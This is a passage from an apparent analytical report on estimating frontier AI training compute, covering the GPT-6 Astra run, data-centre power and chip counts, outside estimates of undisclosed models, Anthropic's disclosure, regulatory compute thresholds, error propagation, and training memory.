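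Huang added that 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next", without naming a model or a date. The news site Infobae took this as the number of GPUs that would train OpenAI's next model, but OpenAI could divide them among several runs or use some to serve customers.

The length of the Astra run is much less certain than the number of chips. Infobae reports 90 to 120 days, without giving a source, and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is calculated by multiplying 100,000 chips by those days and by an assumed price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, which gives $540 million to $1.01 billion, so it is not separate evidence of the run's length.

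If the 90 to 120 days are right, and if OpenAI trained in BF16 at 35% utilization, the chip-time formula gives:

- 100,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- the same for 120 days = 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is roughly 18 to 24 times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The next table changes one premise at a time.

| Premise changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
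|---|---|
| None | 6.8–9.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Speed per chip as low as Reflection's on Beam (405 TFLOP/s) | 3.1–4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8 at the speed of NVIDIA's GB300 record (1,648 TFLOP/s) | 1.3–1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Half the time spent on reinforcement learning at 10% utilization | 4.4–5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| A fifth of the time lost to failures and restarts | 5.4–7.3 × 10²⁶ |
| A run of 60 days | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |
| A run of nine months | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

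The speed per chip and the length of the run affect the result most. For each, the highest value in the table is more than four times the lowest. An error in the number of chips would probably matter less. For example, if the 100,000 included one spare for every eight working chips, the result would fall by 11%.

Even a pessimistic estimate, which assumes a 60-day run at Beam's speed with a fifth of the time lost, comes to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is above the thresholds in both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, so the model's legal classification does not depend on the details OpenAI has not specified.

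It is also unclear how the 100,000 GPUs were used. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. If those models ran on the same chips, the formula includes their compute in Astra's training compute.

### The size of a site and the size of a run

Most announcements describe what a company has installed. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* lists 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 as of September 2026. Under the same assumptions as for Astra, SpaceXAI could reach 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it trained one model on all 550,000 chips for 100 days. But in April 2026 it was training seven models there at once. Splitting those 550,000 chips equally among seven models would give each model about 79,000 chips, fewer than OpenAI used for Astra, and 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

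The older Colossus 1 has 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. In a synchronised run, the faster chips would sit idle for part of each step until the slower ones finished. Tom's Hardware describes the mix as inefficient for training Grok, and SpaceXAI has rented the site to Anthropic, which uses it to run finished models. A list of the world's largest clusters would still include the site's 230,000 chips.

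In October 2025, Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a cluster it had built for Anthropic, was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Anthropic uses the cluster both to train Claude and to run it, so any one training run there could have used at most that many chips at the time. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 is more specific about the training run. Google trained the models on several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, in more than one data centre, but the report doesn't give the number of pods.

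| Model | Chips | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 25,000 A100 | the run, as reported by outsiders |
| Llama 3.1 405B | up to 16,384 H100 | the run, from Meta |
| Grok 4 | about 200,000 GPUs | the site |
| Gemini 2.5 | several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p | the run, from Google |
| Claude | nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | one of the clusters Anthropic uses |
| GPT-6 Astra | more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell | the run, from OpenAI and NVIDIA |
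| Muse Wonder | hundreds of thousands of GPUs | the site |

### How Meta links buildings into one cluster

Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026 and says it trained the model at its "gigawatt-scale Prometheus data center", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Prometheus is a group of buildings in and around New Albany, Ohio. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, which summarises a technical post by Meta, specifies that Meta trained the model on the part of the site built in the first phase of construction, which is now complete. Exame reports that the site has hundreds of thousands of GPUs today and will have about a million when finished. These figures don't show how many of those GPUs Meta used to train Muse Wonder.

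A single building cannot hold that many chips, so Meta had to make several buildings work as one machine. The connections form levels, each slower than the one below it. The lowest level is NVLink, which connects the GPUs within each group of 72. The next is the building's network, which provides 100 gigabytes per second per GPU. Meta rearranged the racks to double the 50 gigabytes per second in NVIDIA's reference design for the GB200, because it expected its clusters to become parts of a much larger one and had projected how much the extra bandwidth would help at different cluster sizes.

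The top level, which Meta calls backend aggregation, is a layer of large switches that connects the networks of different buildings and regions. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives its capacity as 16 to 48 petabits per second between a pair of regions. That is enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send at their full network speed at once. The links from a building's network up to this layer are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1, meaning the building's GPUs can send 4.5 times as much data as the links can carry. If every GPU sends at once, each gets about 22 gigabytes per second, so one gigabyte takes 45 milliseconds to leave the building, compared with 10 milliseconds inside it.

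Distance adds a further delay. Some of the buildings are more than 100 kilometres apart, according to Hardwareluxx, and light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres through glass fibre. When a switch is about to overflow, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving for a full round trip, or about one millisecond. An 800-gigabit-per-second link carries about 100 megabytes in that time. Meta therefore uses switches with unusually large memories for the long links, to store this data instead of dropping it.

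Training can tolerate these slower links if the developer chooses carefully what crosses them. Meta tries to keep the most urgent traffic inside the local networks. Separate copies of the model can be in different buildings because they only need to combine their parameter changes once per step. If each copy of a trillion-parameter model is spread over 1,000 chips, each chip has to send about 2 gigabytes of changes per step, at two bytes per parameter. This takes some 90 milliseconds between buildings. A step in a large run can last several seconds (about six for Apertus 70B, judging by its batch size and speed), so the chips can send most of this data while they compute.

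Running many copies also limits the damage from failures. ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* reports, from Meta's own account, that Prometheus at first had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs. Within a year Meta cut that to about 11. This is still one interruption per 17,000 chip-hours, three times the rate of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would have one every ten minutes, but a failure now stops only the copy of the model it affects.

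Like Reflection, Meta keeps 8 of every 72 GPUs out of the main job as spares in case others fail. With a million GPUs installed, about 890,000 would be working on that job at any time.

### Inferring chips from electrical power

When a company does not publish a chip count, analysts often estimate it from the electricity supply. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity has to match the power its chips draw. Much of the cooling equipment stands on the roof or beside the building, so analysts can count the units and their fans in satellite images and estimate how much heat each can remove. They can check the result against the capacity of the site's substations and gas turbines, which building and air-quality permits often state. Images taken over time also show when each building's cooling was installed, and the building could not have run at full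 load before then.

The conversion is then a division:

number of chips = power of the site / (power per chip × overhead factor)

The power per chip has to include the chip's share of the power used by other computing, storage and networking equipment, such as CPUs and network switches. The overhead factor is the power of the whole site divided by the total power of the chips and this other equipment, so it covers cooling and electrical losses.

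Infobae did the reverse calculation, estimating power from GPU count, for Huang's 400,000 GPUs. At 72 per rack, they would fill 5,556 racks. With 140 kilowatts per rack and an overhead factor of 1.5, the site would need 1.17 gigawatts, which Infobae rounds to 1.2 and calls a hypothesis.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, provides figures for testing those assumptions. It describes 83,000 GB200s in five buildings with a stated total of 150 megawatts. The site has 60 main switchboards, and Meta used to plan for 2.5 megawatts of computing equipment on each. That adds up to exactly 150 megawatts, so the stated total probably leaves out cooling. For this cluster, Meta planned 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment and 0.3 megawatts of cooling per switchboard. That is 180 megawatts in all, or 2.2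 kilowatts per GPU, with an overhead factor of 1.11.

NVIDIA's figure for overhead is higher. Rod Evans, one of its vice presidents, said that cooling, power distribution and conversion take 20% of a data centre's electricity, according to TechRadar's *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*. The other 80% reaches the computing equipment, so the factor is 1.25.

| Assumptions | Power per GPU (kW) | 400,000 GPUs (GW) |
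|---|---|---|
| 140 kW per 72 GPUs, factor 1.5 (Infobae) | 2.9 | 1.17 |
| 140 kW per 72 GPUs, factor 1.25 (NVIDIA) | 2.4 | 0.97 |
| 140 kW per 72 GPUs, factor 1.11 (Meta) | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| Meta's budget for its 83,000 GB200s, scaled up | 2.2 | 0.87 |
| Rubin at 170 kW per 72 GPUs, factor 1.25 | 3.0 | 1.18 |

The 140-kilowatt figure holds up well. It comes to 1.94 kilowatts per GPU, and Meta planned for 1.95, including storage and networks. The factor of 1.5 looks too high for a modern site, and a more realistic factor lowers the answer to between 0.86 and 0.97 gigawatts. Meta's factor of 1.11 is probably somewhat low, because it is a planning figure that cooling exceeded for short periods in summer, and it seems to leave out losses before the electricity reaches the switchboards.

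The type of chip can matter as much as the overhead. Hardwareluxx lists about 120 kilowatts per 72 GPUs for Meta's GB200 systems, 135 for the GB300 and more than 170 for Rubin. If the 400,000 chips are Rubins, 1.2 gigawatts would be about right.

Operators can also limit how much power each chip draws. A GB200 can use up to 1,200 watts, but Ardestani and colleagues calculated that a limit of 80%, or 960 watts, would give the cluster the most total throughput. Each chip becomes a little slower, and the power saved goes to additional chips. In their formula the power needed per GPU is

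g = (p + f) / 0.9

where p is the limit on the GPU and f its share of the power for CPUs, fans and networks. The 0.9 allows for the fact that all parts rarely reach their maximum at the same moment. With 150 megawatts for 83,000 GPUs, g is 1.81 kilowatts and f works out to about 0.67. Without the limit, g would rise to 2.07 kilowatts and the same power would supply only about 72,000 GPUs. An outsider who took the maximum from NVIDIA's data sheet would therefore miss about one chip in eight.

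The power limit reduces the chips' speed less than it reduces their power use. Memory bandwidth stays the same down to 1,000 watts and is 15% lower at 800 watts. Matrix multiplications slow down only if they do a lot of arithmetic per byte. In the chip-time formula, a power limit is one more reason chips run below their listed peak.

The same conversion shows that two of Meta's figures for Prometheus don't match. Meta announced it as a 1-gigawatt project and now plans about a million GPUs there, which would need more than 2 gigawatts at 2.2 kilowatts each. Either Meta has enlarged the project or one of the numbers refers to something else.

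The racks holding Colossus 2's 550,000 chips need about 1.0 gigawatt, or 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts with overhead. Musk wants to add 660,000 GB300s by the end of 2026, which would raise the site's total demand to between 2.5 and 2.8 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware says SpaceXAI is building a power plant for the site that will deliver 1.2 gigawatts. Unless the company gets the rest elsewhere, it could have more chips than it can run at full load.

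Power data and satellite images show at best what a site can support. They cannot show whether the racks have arrived, which chips they contain, or how many models, if any, those chips are training.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips, or training for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which leaves about two thirds for more and faster chips. It measured the trend in run length using 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it came out. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

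OpenAI's runs suggest a different mix. Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, the number of chips rose fourfold, from about 25,000 to 100,000, and each chip's peak BF16 speed rose eightfold, from 312 to 2,500 TFLOP/s. If the reported durations are right, the run length hardly changed. Over four years, that is a growth factor of about 1.4 a year from more chips and 1.7 a year from faster ones. This comparison covers only two runs, and one of the durations has no known source, but it is a reason not to assume that the average trend applies to every company.

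Longer runs eventually stop being worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms make each operation about 3 times as useful. Together this is a factor of 4.05 a year. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its hardware or methods once training has begun. A run of L years must start L years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of 4.05 to the power L. The value of the run is then proportional to

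L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest at L = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. The 90% interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms improved by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, the best length would be about 12 months.

By the same formula, a 12-month run is only 6% worse than one of the optimal length, a four-month run is about 20% worse, and a two-year run is more than 50% worse. Companies therefore lose little by training for less time than the optimum, and they can release the model sooner. If Astra trained for 90 to 120 days, its run was far shorter than the limit, as were those of Llama 3.1 405B, at about 78 days, and DeepSeek-V3, at 54.

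If the trend it measured continues, Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The assumption that a company cannot change anything during a run is not quite realistic. Epoch AI notes that engineers can add newly bought chips partway through, so it leaves growing budgets out of the main calculation.

If training runs stop getting longer, training compute that had been growing fourfold a year would grow only about 2.9-fold a year, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest training runs can grow faster than that for a while, but only by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

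## Outside estimates of undisclosed models and how they compare with disclosures

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor the hardware that trained it, outsiders have to infer every number in the formulas from indirect evidence. They estimate active parameters from the model's price and speed, the amount of training text from comparable open models, and the number of chips from what the company owns or rents. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed an upper limit on the training compute of most of its recent models, which was lower than several outside estimates.

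### Estimating size from price and speed

Developers charge for access to a model per million tokens, with separate prices for text the model reads and text it writes. A model reads all the tokens of a request at once, so arithmetic speed sets the cost, at 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. The number of active parameters that fits a given price is then:

active parameters = price × (1 − margin) × peak speed × utilization × 3,600 / (2 × 10⁶ × cost of a chip-hour)

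OpenAI launched GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens. The table shows what that price implies under different assumptions. The margin is the share of the price left after paying for the chips.

| Chip, in FP8 | Cost of a chip-hour | Margin | Utilization | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $3.20 | none | 60% | 2.1 trillion |
| GB200 | $3.20 | 80% | 60% | 420 billion |
| GB200 | $3.20 | 80% | 30% | 210 billion |
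| H100 | $2.00 | 80% | 30% | 130 billion |

The price therefore gives a firm upper limit of about 2 trillion parameters but little other information about the model's size. To narrow the estimate, analysts compare the model with open models of known size that cloud companies sell at competitive prices.

The speed at which a model writes text can be used to estimate an upper limit on its total parameters. On each pass that writes new text, the chips have to read the weights and the KV cache from memory. A GB300 takes 36 milliseconds to read its full 288 GB, which allows at most 28 passes per second. With software that guesses several tokens ahead and gets about three right per pass, the limit is about 83 tokens per second. If a model has to run across two full racks in turn, each pass takes longer and the user gets text more slowly. A fast model is therefore unlikely to fill several racks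 of such chips. Developers can also make a model faster by leaving part of the memory empty, so a slow model isn't necessarily a large one.

### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 has about 100 billion active parameters and that OpenAI trained it on at least 30 trillion tokens, which is more than either DeepSeek-V3 or Beam was trained on. Some evidence suggests that OpenAI uses more than 30 trillion. Its open model gpt-oss-120b, released in the same month as GPT-5, has 5.1 billion active parameters and took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. Those hours would be enough for 98 trillion tokens at 40% utilization in BF16, or 49 trillion at 20%, which is closer to what real mixture-of-experts runs have achieved.

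The calculation for GPT-5 starts with the rule of thumb:

- pretraining, at minimum: 6 × 100 billion × 30 trillion = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Epoch AI's total, including reinforcement learning: about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other 3.2 × 10²⁵ has to come from additional text, reinforcement learning or both. The total implies 76 trillion tokens of text if reinforcement learning took a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and 42 trillion if the two stages took equal amounts. Neither figure would be surprising, so the total is plausible, but it barely narrows down how the compute was split between the stages.

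Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes GPT-5's run about 2.4 times as large. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 likewise used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year.

The claim that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5 depends on which estimate for GPT-4.5 one uses. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization in BF16, the low ends give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends 5.6 × 10²⁶, both well above the 5 × 10²⁵ estimated for GPT-5. But in its survey of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate only 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5, which is too close to the GPT-5 figure to say which model took more.

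### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

If almost nothing is public about a model's training, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of models for which both are known. It then uses the curve to estimate the compute that would produce the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

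Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the curve in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, one version of the test gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the actual figure, because the model performed better than its compute would suggest. The method will generally overestimate how much compute efficient developers used.

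Reinforcement learning makes this worse. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published figures for several models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, together with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers for OpenAI's models:

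| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Estimating compute from a curve based on benchmark scores would give a far higher figure for o3 than for GPT-4o, though their losses suggest that they had about the same amount of pretraining. It would also give a lower figure for GPT-4.5 than for o3. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, but GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, and its low loss suggests that it had much more pretraining than GPT-4o. This is a reason to prefer the hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5.

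### Grok 4

Epoch AI bases its estimate for Grok 4 on what xAI said about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up training between the two. In its analysis of the resources Grok 4 needed, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, worth about $490 million at $2 an hour. That is 102 days on 100,000 chips or 51 days on 200,000, so xAI's Memphis site could easily have supplied it. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and calls it the largest known run to date.

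The FLOP estimate is hard to reconcile with the H100-hours. At the full BF16 peak, 246 million H100-hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate implies 57% utilization. That is higher than Meta reported for Llama 3 and far higher than anyone has reported for reinforcement learning. xAI may have used FP8 for part of the work, or the H100-hour figure may be too low.

A rough check gives a lower total. At launch, xAI indicated that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3. If pretraining ran for three months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization, it took 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Another three months of reinforcement learning, at about 3.5 times lower utilization, would add 0.9 × 10²⁶, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant, so the 20% difference between the estimates is too small to be meaningful.

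### Guessing from a company's compute supply

Until recently, Anthropic's public hints about training were mostly about cost. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick as saying Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about as much and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though future models would be much bigger.

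Estimates of training compute based only on cost span a wide range. If a run cost $40 million at $4 per H100-hour and reached 30% utilization in BF16, it took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it cost $80 million at $2 per H100-hour and reached 50% utilization in FP8, it took 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is nearly as wide, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵.

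For newer models, analysts have tended to start from the number of chips a company has. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000. At 40% utilization in BF16, 200,000 H100s would take 146 days to complete that run. The total supply limits what a company could have trained, but estimating the compute for a single run also requires knowing what share of the chips it used, which companies do not publish.

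Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used this kind of evidence for Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. He speculated that it had taken around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall compute supply. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of training runs on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar figure and spelled out the steps:

- Anthropic had one to two gigawatts of computing in late 2025, of which 300 megawatts went to pretraining Mythos.
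- That power runs about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips, which reach 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP8.
- Three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

He then derived the model's size from the compute. If a developer trains on r tokens per active parameter, the rule of thumb becomes C = 6 × r × N², so:

N = √(C / 6r)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 40 tokens per parameter, which it had calculated to be close to optimal. Research on mixture-of-experts models suggests tripling that ratio for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at a time. At 120 tokens per active parameter, Mythos would have 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total. For Opus 4, Nesov assumed a quarter of Mythos's compute, about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 H100s, and so half the active parameters, or 650 billion.

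Epoch AI gave a lower estimate for Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. It based this on compute estimates for earlier Claude models and for competitors such as GPT-4.5, and labelled the result speculative. In Epoch AI's database, that label means a margin of a factor of 31 in either direction.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder of Anthropic, each said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many had taken considerably less. Kaplan gave the figure in a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed a common limit on pretraining loss to slow AI development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic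 uses. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that he also confirmed that the figure includes post-training.

The statement covers "most" models and names none of them. McCandlish said that those below 10²⁶ include some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities", so they are not all small models like Haiku. But Anthropic released many models in 2026, so the statement could be true even if the largest, Mythos and Fable, were above 10²⁶. Nesov thinks they probably were, along with Opus 5.5. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below it. Greenblatt's estimate of 10²⁷ for Mythos could therefore still be right.

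It is also unclear what Anthropic counted besides pretraining and post-training. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the predictions of a larger model, Mythos 5. If so, training Opus 4.8 could have taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP while training Mythos 5 took more. Anthropic may have followed the European Commission's rules, which exclude the larger model's training, or used its own definition.

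The disclosure conflicts with some expectations, such as Epoch AI's extrapolation that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. If a leading developer has released only a few, most of the 30 would have to come from other companies. Those companies may well have released that many, since McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he does not have their data.

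### Nesov's revised premises

Nesov guessed that training Opus 4 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if later Opus models are the same size, he had to give up some of his premises after the disclosure. The table shows the changes. The amounts of text are calculated from his other figures.

| Premise for Opus 4.x | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
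| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training text | 78 trillion tokens | 27 trillion tokens |
| Efficiency when serving users | 60–70% | about 40% |

He had assumed FP8 because NVIDIA's newest chips are much faster in that format than in BF16. Switching to BF16 halves the speed of each chip, and also halving the number of chips reduces the total to a quarter.

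The other changes keep the estimate consistent with Anthropic's prices and profits. Nesov had checked his original model size against SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's gross margin on Opus 4.8 was above 80%. With 650 billion active parameters and 60% utilization, reading a million tokens costs about $0.57 on Trainium2 chips, compared with a price of $5. With a quarter of the training compute and 120 tokens per parameter, the model would be half as large and cost half as much to run. The margin would then be too high unless utilization were also halved, to about 30%. Nesov thought it more likely that the model was trained on fewer tokens per parameter and ran at about 40% utilization. The cost per million tokens is then $0.59, almost the same as before.

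The cost of processing input depends on the number of active parameters divided by utilization, so 650 billion active parameters at 60% utilization, 450 billion at 40%, and 325 billion at 30% all fit the same price. Prices could not have shown that the original compute estimate was four times too high.

The training compute for Opus 4 could also fall below Anthropic's limit if the model activates a smaller share of its parameters than the one in eight that Nesov assumes for large models. Several open models activate much less, from one in 18 for DeepSeek-V3 to one in 31 for Trinity Large. Nesov guessed that Opus 4 has 3 trillion parameters in total. If one in 20 were active, it would have 150 billion active parameters, and training it on the original 78 trillion tokens would take 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Serving such a model would cost less per token, so Anthropic's margins would have to be higher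 than reported or its chips less efficient.

Nesov now uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0, about a quarter of his earlier estimate for Mythos. He also lowered his forecast for the larger model that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ in FP8 to perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁷ in BF16. Anthropic has confirmed neither number.

### Algorithmic progress and compute thresholds

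According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains in capability to better algorithms rather than more compute, and he expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms. He concluded that a law that covers only models above 10²⁶ FLOP, as California's does, would then miss some of the most capable ones. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had already fallen outside regulation for this reason.

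Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported the California law, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors and said the company considers that reasonable. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much they speed up research, instead of relying on the size of a training run.

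On LessWrong, backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than assumed in the proposal, smaller clusters could be dangerous sooner. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and one of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than modelled in Plan A, so a pause in development could not last as long.

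Nesov was less sure, because the relevant figure is the compute needed for the dangerous capabilities, not for a typical Claude model. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods developed since then make training three times as efficient, a model of the same ability would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, which is somewhat reassuring for now. But if efficiency keeps improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the requirement would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years, and Anthropic's proposed threshold would have the same problem.

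### How errors combine

An estimate from chips and time multiplies several uncertain numbers, so the errors multiply too. Suppose an analyst knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.3, the days to within 1.5, the utilization to within 1.3 and the speed for the number format to within 2. If every error went in the same direction, the result would be off by 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 2 = 5.1 times. This is unlikely when the errors are independent, because some will usually offset others. The combined factor is then:

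F = exp √(ln² 1.3 + ln² 1.5 + ln² 1.3 + ln² 2) = exp 0.885 = 2.4

An estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP would thus have a range of 4 × 10²⁶ to 2.4 × 10²⁷. The next table shows how much each input contributes and how far the range would shrink if the developer disclosed it.

| Input | Uncertainty | Share of the total (squared logarithms) | Combined factor if known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.3 times | 9% | 2.3 |
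| Days | 1.5 times | 21% | 2.2 |
| Utilization | 1.3 times | 9% | 2.3 |
| Number format | 2 times | 61% | 1.7 |

The estimate would improve a lot if the developer revealed the number format, but hardly at all if it confirmed the chip count. The inputs look similar for GPT-4.5, a real undisclosed run. Epoch AI's ranges amount to a factor of about 1.6 for the number of chips and 1.35 for the number of days, and with the same uncertainty about utilization and format, the combined factor is 2.5.

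The formula assumes that the errors are independent, but they often aren't. Utilization tends to be lower in faster formats, so errors about utilization and format can partly cancel, as with DeepSeek-V3. Other errors reinforce each other. An analyst who overestimates how much a company is willing to spend on one run will probably overestimate both the chips and the days. If those two errors always go in the same direction, the combined factor rises from 2.4 to 2.7. Nesov's original figure for Opus was about four times too high under his revised premises because his changes to the chips and the format both lowered the estimate.

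When an analyst instead estimates compute from a model's size, independent uncertainties of a factor of 2 in parameters and tokens combine to a factor of 2.7. The uncertainty is larger if the analyst assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, because compute then grows with the square of the size. A model twice as large as assumed would have taken four times the compute. In the other direction, uncertainty in compute leads to a smaller uncertainty in size. Nesov's estimate of Opus's compute fell to a quarter, but his estimate of its active parameters fell by only about a third.

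### Disclosure among open models

Estimates for closed models take typical figures for training text, hardware utilization and benchmark scores from open models, but developers of open models often publish less with each release. In *What Carries Forward*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documents for 41 open releases from 17 model families against 24 pretraining criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment of what AI developers disclose. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for the compute used in final training, and only two met the one for development time.

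The criteria are strict enough that some releases failed despite giving chip-hours or a compute budget, because they did not explain the method or separate pretraining from later stages. Outsiders can often make a good estimate from such partial information, as with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, so the count understates how many open models are usable for comparison.

Developers often disclosed less about later models in the same family. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the total disclosure score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. On the four criteria about compute, later releases gained credit six times and lost it ten times. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 3 for the latest. Even OLMo, whose developers publish its training data and code, lost credit for training compute between its second and third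 versions.

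## Memory needed for training

The number of operations determines how long a training run takes on a given set of chips, but the chips also need enough memory. Training takes far more memory than storing the finished model. For every parameter, the chips keep several other numbers used only to update it. The parameters and these extra numbers make up the training state. An outsider who knows a model's total number of parameters can estimate the size of its training state by multiplying that number by the memory needed per parameter.

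### The 16-byte rule

Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, calculated that the training state takes 16 bytes per parameter. Their figure is for mixed-precision training, in which the chips do most of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format but update the parameters in FP32. It also assumes that the developer uses Adam, a very common optimizer. An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. A gradient is the number that the backward pass calculates for each parameter to show how the model's error depends on it. The 16 bytes are:

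- 2 for the parameter in the 16-bit format, which the forward and backward passes use
- 2 for its gradient, also in 16 bits
- 4 for a full-precision copy of the parameter, to which Adam applies its changes
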